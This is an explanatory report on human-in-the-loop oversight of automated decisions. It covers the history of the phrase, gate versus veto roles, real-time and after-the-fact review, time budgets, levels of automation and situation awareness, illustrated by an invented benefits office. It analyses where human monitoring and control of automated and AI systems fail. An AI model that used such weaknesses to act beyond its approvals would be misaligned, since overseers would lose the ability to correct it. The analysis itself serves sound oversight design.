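# Human-in-the-loop oversight of automated decisions: what it means, when a person must act, and where one person's intervention falls short

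## What does it mean to put a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a decision that software would otherwise make alone. Organisations usually include one to catch the software's mistakes before they hurt anybody. For example, a loan officer confirms a scoring program's proposed refusal, or a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked suspicious patches. Governments favour this arrangement. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, gathered 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give guidance on it.

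Putting a human in the loop is one way to try to provide human oversight, which means monitoring an automated process and intervening where needed to reduce harm. Oversight requires people with both the preparation and the power to do this.

An automated decision is a decision about a person or an action that software produces. The software need not involve AI. A spreadsheet that refuses housing support to everyone above a certain income produces automated decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, covers systems with and without AI in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its examples include benefit eligibility, credit approval, recruitment and medical diagnosis. The EDPS also warns against assuming that a decision is no longer automated whenever a person supervises it, because that person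 often just goes along with what the software suggested.

### The loop in control engineering

The word "loop" comes from engineering, where it meant something one could draw on paper. *The Human Operator in Control Systems* (Bekey, 1969), a NASA-sponsored tutorial, describes a person who feeds inputs to "the plant" (engineers' term for the machine or process being controlled) and gets information back about what it is doing. Steering a car works this way, as does keeping a furnace at a set temperature by hand.

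In the wartime version, a gunner followed a moving target. Let i(t) be the direction the gun should point at time t, and r(t) the direction it does point. A display shows the gap, e(t) = i(t) − r(t), and the gunner turns a handwheel to bring it as close to zero as possible. Turning the wheel changes r(t), the change shows up on the display, and the gunner corrects again. Research on such tasks began with tank turrets and anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, according to Bekey, and later spread to aircraft, spacecraft, submarines and cars.

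Engineers treated the person in this diagram as a part with specifications. Bekey lists some of them: fingers can tap about 8 to 10 times a second, and performance drops with boredom and fatigue but usually recovers with rest. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of the phrase and finds that its early users did not rate the human operator very highly. Birmingham and Taylor, writing in 1954, thought a control system worked best when the operator's job was no more complex, mathematically, than that of a simple amplifier, and they wanted mechanical parts to replace people wherever feasible. They also saw a need for people to monitor machines for safety, but they treated monitoring as a separate job from being in the loop, which is nearly the reverse of how the phrase is used today.

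Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that a decision about a loan or a benefit has no loop in it. In a control loop, information flows in from a machine's sensors and instructions flow back to the same machine. A decision system draws information from many sources, and nobody routinely sends the outcome back to each of them. Wilson and colleagues also point out that in everyday speech, "keep me in the loop" means "keep me informed, and I probably won't need to do anything", whereas the operator in a control loop is there to act.

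The missing return path matters in practice. A driver who turns the wheel the wrong way sees the car drift within a second, but a caseworker who wrongly approves a refusal often sees no result, because the claimant goes away and the next file comes up. Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" makes systems sound safer than they are, and call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

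### Pilots, weapons and labelled data

People probably used "in the loop" in this technical sense during the 1940s, but the earliest clear use in print that Anderson and Fort could find is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In 1963 Joseph Shea, the manager of the Apollo programme, called "man out of the loop" one of many catch phrases already in use. Their first example of "on the loop" dates from 2000 and has little to do with supervision; it concerns devices that let people feel virtual museum objects. By 2011 writers were applying the phrase to people who monitor the planning of drone missions.

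The phrase then spread to three fields, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects each with a different job for the human.

The oldest is the operation of aircraft and industrial plants. As automatic systems took over more of the steering and regulating, operators went from moving the controls to watching the instruments and preventing unintended harm. The human's role here is to be a safeguard in case the machine gets something wrong.

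*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons into three classes. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both while supervised by an operator who can override it, meaning cancel or replace its choices. An out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input. If supervision is very limited, the organisations consider an on-the-loop weapon to be effectively out of the loop and count it as fully autonomous.

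Official US terms did not correspond exactly to "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matches the first to the Defense Department's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and the second to its "autonomous weapon system", but the department's definition of the latter includes the former. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that there is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The wish for a human to authorise force has also lasted. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans.

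Machine learning researchers had adopted the phrase by the early 1990s to describe a person who trains an algorithm. In one common set-up, the program picks out the examples it is least certain how to classify, a person labels them, and the program learns from the labels before picking again. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a genuine loop but add that nobody designed it for oversight. That seems right, because someone who labels photographs improves a future model and may never see a decision about a real applicant.

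Mitchell and colleagues point out that the three jobs now often fall to the same person. Somebody who uses an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal using software tools) has to prevent harm and authorise important actions, while the developer may use the record of those approvals to train the next model. This overlap helps explain why two people can agree that a system needs a human in the loop but mean quite different people. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the examples of an annotator who labels training data and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

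### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the process needs that person's contribution to produce a decision. A human is on the loop when the process runs by default while the person watches it and can stop or change it. A human is out of the loop when the process runs and nobody can stop or change it.

A person can be in the loop, on the loop, or out of the loop in the same car. Baum and Laux define the first two by whether the person is a required step or an outside correction. They describe a self-driving car that will not change lanes until someone inside confirms, so that person is in the loop for lane changes. The same car chooses its own route around traffic and follows it unless the person picks another, so the person is on the loop for routing. When an obstacle appears, the car brakes before anyone could react, so the person is out of the loop at that moment, even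 though they are in the front seat with their eyes open.

Whether a person is in the loop depends on which process is meant and what it includes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the example of a lift. If the task is moving the cabin up and down, there has been no human in the loop since lift operators disappeared. If the task includes deciding when to call the lift and which floor to go to, every passenger is in the loop. Few people who promise a human in the loop state which loop they mean, though they ought to.

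### Four definitions

Scholars and regulators define the idea differently. The table compares three sources already mentioned with a fourth, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Gaube, Langer and colleagues developed their definition after a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Crootof and colleagues define "human in the loop", and the other three sources define "human oversight".

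| Source | Core wording | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crootof and colleagues | "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision" | One individual | During that decision |
| Green | "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision" | A person exercising judgment | At the moment of output |
| EDPS | "the active involvement of at least one human operator" in monitoring and evaluating, with the ability to intervene | One operator or more | Any stage in principle, with a focus on real time |
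| Gaube and colleagues | "Deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" | One or more people, often in different roles | In real time and over longer periods |

The first definition comes from Crootof and colleagues, who chose it because it reflects how most regulators think. They also call it "problematic" in a footnote and misleading a few pages later, because it hides the many other people who shape an automated system. They still apply it broadly to people involved in a single decision, including a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool and a lawyer who changes the search settings of a document-review program halfway through. They also include some people whom others would describe as on the loop.

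The human in their definition also doesn't have to do the job well. Someone who rubber-stamps outputs, routinely approving them without judging them, is still in the loop. Crootof and Kaminski had each argued in earlier work that human involvement must be meaningful to count. They dropped that condition here because they wanted to study the law as it is, and the law often puts people into processes without making sure they can do anything useful there.

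Green's standard example is a judge who looks at an algorithm's risk assessment and decides then and there whether to follow its recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Green explicitly leaves out democratic and institutional ways of governing algorithms, such as people's councils and public task forces, in order to test the kind of oversight that policies actually prescribe, but ends up preferring institutional oversight.

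The EDPS asks more of the operator, who must monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions instead of serving as a formality, and "effective" when it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The EDPS acknowledges that people can also oversee a system before it is used, but it concentrates on real-time oversight because an operator can then still intervene before the output takes effect.

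Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among more people, in layers. An operator may watch single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer monitors how the operators and developers communicate. Their definition requires oversight to be "deliberate", so an employee who happens to notice a problem doesn't count. Somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their definition covers only AI systems, so it would exclude the spreadsheet with the income rule, although nothing in their reasoning seems to depend on the system using AI.

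Crootof and colleagues, like Green, assume that one person judges a decision at one moment, though neither states this strictly. Green never writes that the judgment must come from a single human, but the example is a lone judge and the exclusions are collective bodies. Crootof and colleagues allow that their definition arguably covers a system in which a person immediately reviews an automated decision before anyone carries it out, so their "moment" can last until the decision takes effect. We can call this the individual-centred model, in which one person judges one decision at the moment it is made. The EDPS relaxes the assumption of one person and mostly keeps the assumption of one moment, while Gaube and colleagues give up both.

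### A benefits office

An invented example shows why these choices matter. A benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day, and software decides all of them. It gets 960 right and 40 wrong. In some of the 40, it refuses people who qualify, and in the others, it pays people who don't. The numbers are the same whether the software uses fixed rules or a machine-learning model.

The office employs four reviewers, and each has six hours a day for checking cases. If they check every application, each reviewer handles 250 a day and has about 86 seconds for each one. In that time the reviewer has to open the file, read the application, compare it with the software's decision, and make up their mind. On average, ten of the 250 decisions each reviewer checks are wrong.

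Some of the ten will be awkward. The EDPS says an eligibility system should hand a case over to a person when, for example, income records contradict what the applicant declared, or the applicant faces hardship that no document proves. The software in this office doesn't do this, and every file looks equally finished when it arrives.

Reviewers are in the loop if no decision letter can go out until one of them approves it. They are on the loop if letters go out at five o'clock unless a reviewer stops one. They are out of the loop, whatever their job title, if the software sends each letter as soon as it reaches a decision.

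The office also has a team leader who never handles live cases. Every Friday the leader reads a batch of the week's refusals and notices that many of the wrong ones went to people with two part-time jobs. Under the definitions of Crootof and colleagues and Green, the leader is neither a human in the loop nor doing human oversight, because the decisions have already been issued. A reviewer who clicks "approve" after three seconds without reading the file does count as a human in the loop for Crootof and colleagues. For Gaube and colleagues, the leader's Friday reading can also count as oversight, provided the office has assigned the leader that task and some way to get the rule changed.

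## How does the timing of a person's involvement change what they can do?

What a person can do depends on when they see the decision and whether the process waits for them. A reviewer who sees a refusal letter before it goes out can stop it but has no say over the rule behind it. A team leader who reads the refusals on Friday can get the rule changed, but it is too late to recall the letters that went out on Tuesday.

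### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux think that "in" and "on" the loop confuse people because they sound like physical positions. They prefer to ask what causes the decision. On their account, every decision has to go through a person in the loop, while a person on the loop can intervene from outside a process that otherwise runs by itself.

Imagining that the reviewer is away is an easy way to tell whether a system needs a person's approval or only lets a person step in. Suppose all four reviewers at the benefits office are ill on Monday. If a reviewer must approve each letter, 1,000 applications sit in a queue and nobody gets a letter. If letters go out unless a reviewer stops them, all 1,000 leave at five o'clock, including the 40 wrong ones.

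A judge who receives a computed risk score still has to decide whether to grant parole, so Baum and Laux count the judge as in the loop. They count a warehouse safety operator as on the loop because the robots find and pick items without the operator, who watches camera feeds and overall figures and steps in when something looks wrong. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, makes nearly the same distinction but doesn't mention causes.

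Whether it is safer to require a person's approval before a system acts or to let the system act unless a person stops it depends on the decision. If approval is required and nobody gives it, the system does nothing, which is good for a missile launcher but bad for an applicant who has no money for food. An inattentive approver still has to click something, which leaves a record of approvals. If the person's job is only to stop the system, an inattentive person does nothing, and the log looks the same as if they had checked everything and found no problems.

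### From approval to veto

Engineers have long used a finer scale, the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a widely cited version in 2000, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reproduces in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). This report adds the right-hand column below.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
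|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Nothing happens |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, then a few, then just one | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer has already acted |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The computer has already acted |
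| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The computer has already acted |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | The computer has already acted |

At level 5 the software acts only if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. A reviewer might read the same file on the same screen at both levels, with the same power to block the letter, but at level 6 the letter goes out if they do nothing. From level 7 upwards, the person finds out too late to prevent anything, if they find out at all. The scale has no level for someone who wrote the rules beforehand, because each level describes how a single decision is made.

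A deadline alone does not change a person's role from approving an action to stopping one that would otherwise go ahead. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of software that analyses data together with its user, describes a program that suggests merging or splitting items and gives the user some time to accept or decline. The program acts when the user clicks "accept". If it drops the suggestion when time runs out, it still needs the user's approval to act.

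Shneiderman calls the scale "mind-limiting" because a single line makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control, and would rather measure the two separately. The benefits office's software, for example, could draft all 1,000 decisions and also let reviewers rerun any of them with corrected facts, which would combine high automation with high human control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and software can do any of these while a person does the rest. These are fair criticisms of the scale as a measure of progress, but software that must wait for a person's approval still differs from software that can act unless a person objects.

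### Before, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux group people on the loop by when they act. In synchronous oversight, a person reviews an output in real time and can act before it takes effect. In asynchronous oversight, a person reviews the output after it has taken effect. In anticipatory oversight, people set limits on what the system may do, either before launch or between periods of running.

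Review is real-time if it happens before the output takes effect and after-the-fact if it happens afterward, regardless of how much time has passed. A reviewer who stops an unsent letter after 23 hours is doing real-time review, while an engineer who opens a robot's log ten seconds after it dropped a crate is doing after-the-fact review.

Only real-time review can change the decision at hand. An after-the-fact reviewer may get a refusal reversed and the arrears paid, but that is a new decision, and the claimant has still spent a month without money. People who set limits in advance cannot judge individual cases because nobody has applied yet. They can only rule out a type of decision, for example by forbidding the software to refuse anyone with two part-time jobs.

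One person can intervene at several of these times. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The clinician can override the priority the system gives a patient, which is real-time review if it happens before staff act on that priority. The clinician can also adjust the threshold for future alarms, or tell senior staff or the supplier about a pattern the system missed.

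After-the-fact review often leads to advance limits. When the team leader's Friday reading results in a new rule, that rule can keep last week's mistakes from affecting next week's applicants. Advance limits can also define when a system should call a person. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) gives tripwires, uncertainty thresholds and triggered hand-offs as examples, and argues that such limits extend the other forms of oversight without replacing them.

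### Lane changes, routes and brakes

The self-driving car from Baum and Laux's example is useful here because its three functions leave the occupant such different amounts of time.

The car waits for the occupant's approval before changing lanes, so the occupant acts as a gate. If they are daydreaming, the car stays behind a slow lorry and they arrive late. A gate is a sensible choice here because waiting does little harm.

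When a car chooses its own route, an occupant who objects before a turn can still change the route, so the objection counts as real-time review. A minute after the turn, the objection comes after the fact. The car can go back, but it has already made the detour.

The occupant is out of the loop when the car brakes for an obstacle, but other people may still be involved before or after. Engineers who study the recording of a needless emergency stop are reviewing it after the fact, too late to help during the stop itself. If they then change how certain the software must be before it brakes, they are setting an advance limit on its later decisions.

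A self-driving car cannot choose or change its destination without its occupant, so the occupant is a gate for that purpose. The occupant is also supposed to take over if the driving software malfunctions. Baum and Laux worry about giving both jobs to one person, because people who are part of a process may find it hard to keep a critical distance from it.

### The time budget

To change a decision in time, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Call the times these steps take n, u, d and a. Let T be the time between the first sign that the person could see and the moment the decision takes effect. Real-time review can work only if

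n + u + d + a < T

The time for acting, a, must include the time the intervention takes to work. Suppose a child steps into the road 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 13.9 metres a second. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres a second every second, it needs about 12 metres to stop. That leaves 3 metres, which the car covers in roughly 0.2 seconds. A driver would have to see the child, grasp the danger, decide to brake and get a foot onto the pedal in that time, which a person can't do, though software may be able to react fast enough.

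In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) examine the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The driving software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. It misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds, including as a vehicle and a bicycle, and predicted a collision only 1.5 seconds before impact. The driver got the first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down for around six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

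Anyone watching the road might have had several seconds to respond, but a driver who relied on the warning had 0.2 seconds because the software did not alert them sooner. A company that expects people to respond to alarms therefore needs to count from the alarm when it calculates whether they have enough time.

Now suppose that the benefits office holds every letter for 24 hours. A reviewer who wants ten minutes with a file fits easily into that window, as long as somebody is at work during it. (A letter held from Friday evening goes out on Saturday evening, when the office is empty.)

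The reviewers don't have time to read every letter. Four reviewers with six hours each have 1,440 minutes a day between them, enough for 144 ten-minute reviews, so the other 856 letters go out unread. If the office picks the 144 at random, they will contain about six of the 40 wrong decisions on average, so around 34 get through even if the reviewers catch every error in the letters they read. Holding letters for 48 hours wouldn't help, because another 1,000 applications arrive in the meantime. So besides meeting the time budget, the office must make sure that the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one needs doesn't exceed the minutes that reviewers have.

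A limit set in advance can ease this. If the software holds only the 100 most doubtful cases a day and sends the rest immediately, reviewers get more than 14 minutes for each. They also stop delaying most of the 960 people whose decisions were right. Whether this catches more errors depends on how many of the 40 wrong decisions are among those 100. If the software doesn't flag a wrong decision as doubtful, the letter goes out without review.

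Missing the deadline to intervene matters less if someone can undo the decision. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that banks catch some fraud as it happens and some later, but still in time to reverse the transaction. Review after the fact works well enough there, but less well for a refused claimant, who can receive arrears but may have lost a flat in the meantime. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that when an AI agent requests approval after an irreversible action, the request is only a notification.

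An organisation also has some choice about when a decision takes effect. If the office wants to stop paying an existing claimant, it could end the payments on the day of the letter, or keep paying for a month while the claimant objects. If a reviewer upholds an objection in the third week, that is after-the-fact review under the first policy and real-time review under the second. The second policy would give reviewers more time to act before the payments stop, without the office hiring anyone, but the office would pay some people for a month longer than it should.

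Extra time doesn't help if nobody can understand the problem. Manheim and Homewood describe a car's fuel injection as too fast for human supervision. Their other example is AI-written changes to complicated software, where even the developers often don't know what a change will affect. In the time budget, u can be longer than T even when T is a week. They think automated tests or formal proofs can help with such changes, but that having someone watch them in real time isn't meaningful oversight.

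### How much of the decision comes from the person?

Chiodo and colleagues sort the same arrangements by how much the person contributes. They borrow from computability theory, the part of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve. Theorists in this field study what a program could do if it could consult an "oracle", a box that answers questions the program cannot answer by itself. Chiodo and colleagues replace the box with a person whose answers the programmer cannot predict and so cannot build into the program. They do not assume that this person is correct or even consistent, and they allow for someone who chooses their moral outlook each morning by flipping a coin.

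A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer can affect which results are still possible. Permission to press an emergency stop doesn't count. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

- In trivial monitoring, the program asks no real queries. The person can let it finish or halt it. Mathematically, the program computes a total function, meaning that it has a result for every input without any help.
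- In endpoint action, the program does its work, asks one real query and issues the answer as the result. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns its whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
- In involved interaction, the program asks more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, and can use each answer in choosing the next question. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

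Their example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it shows the driver one route to accept or reject. Under endpoint action, it offers several, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient. Under involved interaction, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may then suggest taking the train or choosing a date nearer the sibling's birthday.

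Oversight arrangements that are nearly equivalent mathematically can differ in practice. Answering a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions is nearly equivalent to choosing once from a menu of 2²⁰ routes, but people won't read through a menu of over a million routes, whereas they can answer 20 questions.

Chiodo and colleagues classify oversight differently from Baum and Laux. If a reviewer must approve each letter before it leaves but cannot alter it, Baum and Laux count the reviewer as in the loop, because no letter leaves without approval. Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop, because the reviewer cannot contribute to the letter's content. If the reviewer could replace a refusal with an award, they would call the role endpoint action. "In the loop" can therefore mean that the process needs a person's permission or that it uses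 their judgment, and an office can easily require permission without using the person's judgment.

Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because the person can steer the work while it is going on, and each question reveals something about what the program is doing. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that an AI agent ask when it is unsure what the user wants, before it does a lot of work on the wrong task. However, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that somebody who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in a detail that comes later.

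The case for involved interaction is mostly theoretical, and the theory ignores time limits because it treats the person as an oracle that answers instantly. A reviewer with 86 seconds for each application has about 17 seconds per question if the software asks five. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that long exchanges tire people and that many small questions may barely change the result. They also say that longer exchanges weaken accountability by making it harder to tell whose contribution caused an error. Trivial monitoring has the advantage that a person only has to recognise that something is wrong to halt a process, whereas correcting it requires being able to do the task.

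### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood use "control" for technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation. They use "oversight" for work done afterwards or in policy and governance, such as hearing appeals, repairing mistakes and reporting accidents. They generally classify having a human in the loop as control. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if it comes with control, since an alarm about unusual behaviour is useless unless somebody can then stop the system.

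In Manheim and Homewood's factory example, machines make a product and a human inspector rejects the faulty items. The inspector's role depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is only the machines, the inspector oversees finished work from outside, but if it also includes the inspector, then he or she is a human in the loop who keeps faulty goods from leaving. They leave the choice to management but want it written down.

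Baum and Laux's test also depends on where the boundary of the process is drawn. A benefits reviewer is outside the software that computes a decision but may be a necessary step in the process that issues letters. The table treats issuing letters as the process.

| What the person does | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues | Manheim and Homewood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must approve each letter, cannot alter it | In the loop | Trivial monitoring | Control |
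| Must choose the outcome after the software's analysis | In the loop | Endpoint action | Control |
| Can stop a letter within 24 hours | On the loop, real-time | Trivial monitoring | Active oversight that triggers control |
| Reads last week's refusals | On the loop, after the fact | Outside the scheme | Oversight |
| Programs a limit on what the software may refuse | On the loop, in advance | Outside the scheme | Control |

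The last row is the hardest to fit into a common vocabulary, because Baum and Laux classify setting a limit in advance as a form of being on the loop, the position they reserve for oversight, while Manheim and Homewood classify it as control.

### Is an overseer always on the loop?

Baum and Laux make a stronger claim, that human oversight in the proper sense always happens from on the loop. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor a process and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks of AI. They add that an overseer, in that role, is never a necessary link in producing the decision, so someone who must click "approve" is acting as part of the process when they do so.

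Most people use the word "oversight" more broadly. *Agent-Native Applications* describes human oversight as checkpoints and requests for human review. Chiodo and colleagues define a human in the loop as a way of embedding human oversight in a machine. Even Manheim and Homewood, who classify the human in the loop as control, write at one point of "ongoing oversight, often called 'human in the loop'". *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's categories but also reports a broad common meaning that easily includes a gatekeeper, which is supervision by at least one person who typically has authority to influence the system.

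The hardest example to classify comes from Gaube and colleagues, including Baum and Laux. A radiologist corrects errors in an AI-generated report on one patient, which they describe as real-time oversight. But if the hospital requires a radiologist's signature before any report goes out, the radiologist also acts as a gate.

Baum and Laux answer that one person can hold two roles. The radiologist is in the loop when signing and on the loop when checking. This preserves the claim but makes it about roles, and it would be hard to find the moment when a radiologist reading a draft switches from one role to the other.

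The claim is therefore wrong as a description of ordinary usage. As a proposal for how to use the word, it has the advantage of excluding reviewers who approve everything unread. But the rest of the definition already excludes them, because they aren't monitoring anything. A careful, well-trained gatekeeper with the power to refuse meets every other condition, and would become an overseer without working any differently if the office let letters go out while they were on a break.

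The better argument for keeping the overseer outside the decision process is independence. A gatekeeper has a queue to clear and is partly judging their own work, so Baum and Laux recommend that someone at another level of the organisation also check the process. That is a good reason to add a second person, but the gatekeeper can still be an overseer.

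## What must a person know in order to step in at the right moment?

A reviewer with the power and plenty of time to stop a letter may still let a wrong one go because nothing about it looked wrong. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) write in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* that an overseer needs both the ability to intervene and enough knowledge to understand what a system is doing. A job description can grant the ability to intervene, but the knowledge is harder to supply because it has to be up to date when the overseer needs it.

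### Noticing, understanding and foreseeing

People who study pilots, drivers and plant operators call this knowledge situation awareness. The standard account, Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), divides it into three levels: noticing what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next.

A driver on a motorway sees brake lights three cars ahead (level 1), realises that the traffic is stopping (level 2), and expects the car directly in front to brake in a second or two (level 3). A driver who only reaches level 1 sees the same lights but brakes later.

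The levels of situation awareness apply to paperwork too. Suppose the benefits office's software counts one wage twice whenever an applicant has two part-time jobs. A reviewer with good situation awareness notices the two employers, works out that the income total is too high, and foresees that the office will refuse someone who qualifies unless someone stops the letter before five o'clock. Another reviewer might never open the page with the wages. A third might see both wages but not add them up, and a fourth might find the error but think the letter goes out tomorrow.

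In Endsley's account, people can go through the levels out of order because what they expect also affects where they look, so a reviewer who has heard about the two-job problem will check the wages first.

Her best-known way of measuring awareness is to freeze a simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screens, and ask the person questions such as which aircraft is closest and which two are about to come into conflict. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record. This measures awareness separately from performance, which is useful because someone who doesn't know what is going on can still get through an uneventful shift without a mistake.

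### What the person and the machine need to know about each other

When two people work on one task, there are some things they both need to know. Shared situation awareness is how closely their knowledge of those things matches. Neither needs to know everything the other knows. A surgeon and an anaesthetist both need to know that the patient is losing blood, but only the anaesthetist needs to remember the exact dose of the sedative.

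The idea also applies to a person and a machine, if we say a machine "knows" something only when it holds the data and can act on them. Four pieces of knowledge matter most for stepping in, and the table shows what happens in the benefits office when one is missing.

| Knowledge | Who or what needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system has perceived | The reviewer | The screen shows "income above limit", and the reviewer can't see that the software counted a wage twice |
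| What the system is about to do | The reviewer | The reviewer finds the error at ten past five, after the letter has gone |
| Where the system's competence ends | The reviewer | The reviewer gives a two-job household the same quick glance as a single pensioner |
| Whether the person is attending | The software, or whoever runs it | Letters go out on a day when nobody has opened the queue |

Any one of these gaps in knowledge can make it impossible for reviewers to follow a manager's instruction to stop every wrong letter before it leaves. If reviewers have each of the four pieces of knowledge 90% of the time, and the gaps occur independently, they have all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

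Saghafian and colleagues report a similar list from a 2018 review of robots that share control with people. Users should be able to ask why the system did one thing instead of another, when it succeeds or fails, when they can trust it, and how to correct its errors. The list leaves out whether the person is paying attention, which can be dangerous when designers rely on that person in an emergency. For example, a driver may expect the car to brake when its software is designed to leave braking to the driver.

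Knowing the limits of a system's competence also helps a person recognize when not to intervene. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions, even when several alarms sounded at once. Someone who stops every letter that looks slightly odd will catch more of the 40 wrong decisions but also delay many of the 960 right ones.

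### The ironies of automation

People who supervise automatic systems tend to lose this knowledge because the systems work without their help, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. When the automation fails, a person who has only been watching the task understands the situation less well than someone doing it would, and is often out of practice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) gave the classic explanation, drawing mostly on industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

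Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge commented that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

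An operator who notices a problem may still know little about what led up to it. People who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and has to act on minimal information.

Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge argued that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Inexperienced operators who change a setting tend to overshoot and then overcorrect, so the plant swings around the target. An emergency that requires a takeover usually requires unusual actions too, so the person needs more skill than normal when they have less. She worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the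 next generation of operators would not have those skills.

Good automation can also hide its own failure. If a tank has a slowly growing leak, a controller can keep the level constant by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open and the tank starts to empty. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor themselves for unusual corrections of this kind.

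Her most serious irony is that the person monitoring the computer "has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to make sure the decisions are right. The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. A person can at most judge whether the results seem acceptable, and it is unclear why human judgment should be good enough for that if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions.

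Bainbridge's conclusion is a little too strong for the benefits office. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, at least when the person can see the inputs. A reviewer who couldn't process 1,000 applications can still notice that the computer has added two wages of £600 and got £1,800. Her conclusion does apply where the only way to check the computer's answer is to run the computer again.

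Bainbridge suggested several remedies in "Ironies of Automation". Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. A plant that is cheap and simple to stop should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

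### How much readiness do people lose?

Endsley and David Kaber tested part of this in a 1999 experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They divided a simulated control task into four jobs: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing the best option and carrying it out. Each job could go to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people did the task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times so that the researchers could see how people recovered.

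People performed best when the computer carried out the chosen action, as long as the automation worked. They recovered worse from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. An organisation that judges performance only when the automation is working would therefore pick the arrangement that does worst when it fails.

The experiment may understate the problem. Its participants saw several failures in a short time and so had reason to expect another, whereas a real operator may go years without seeing any.

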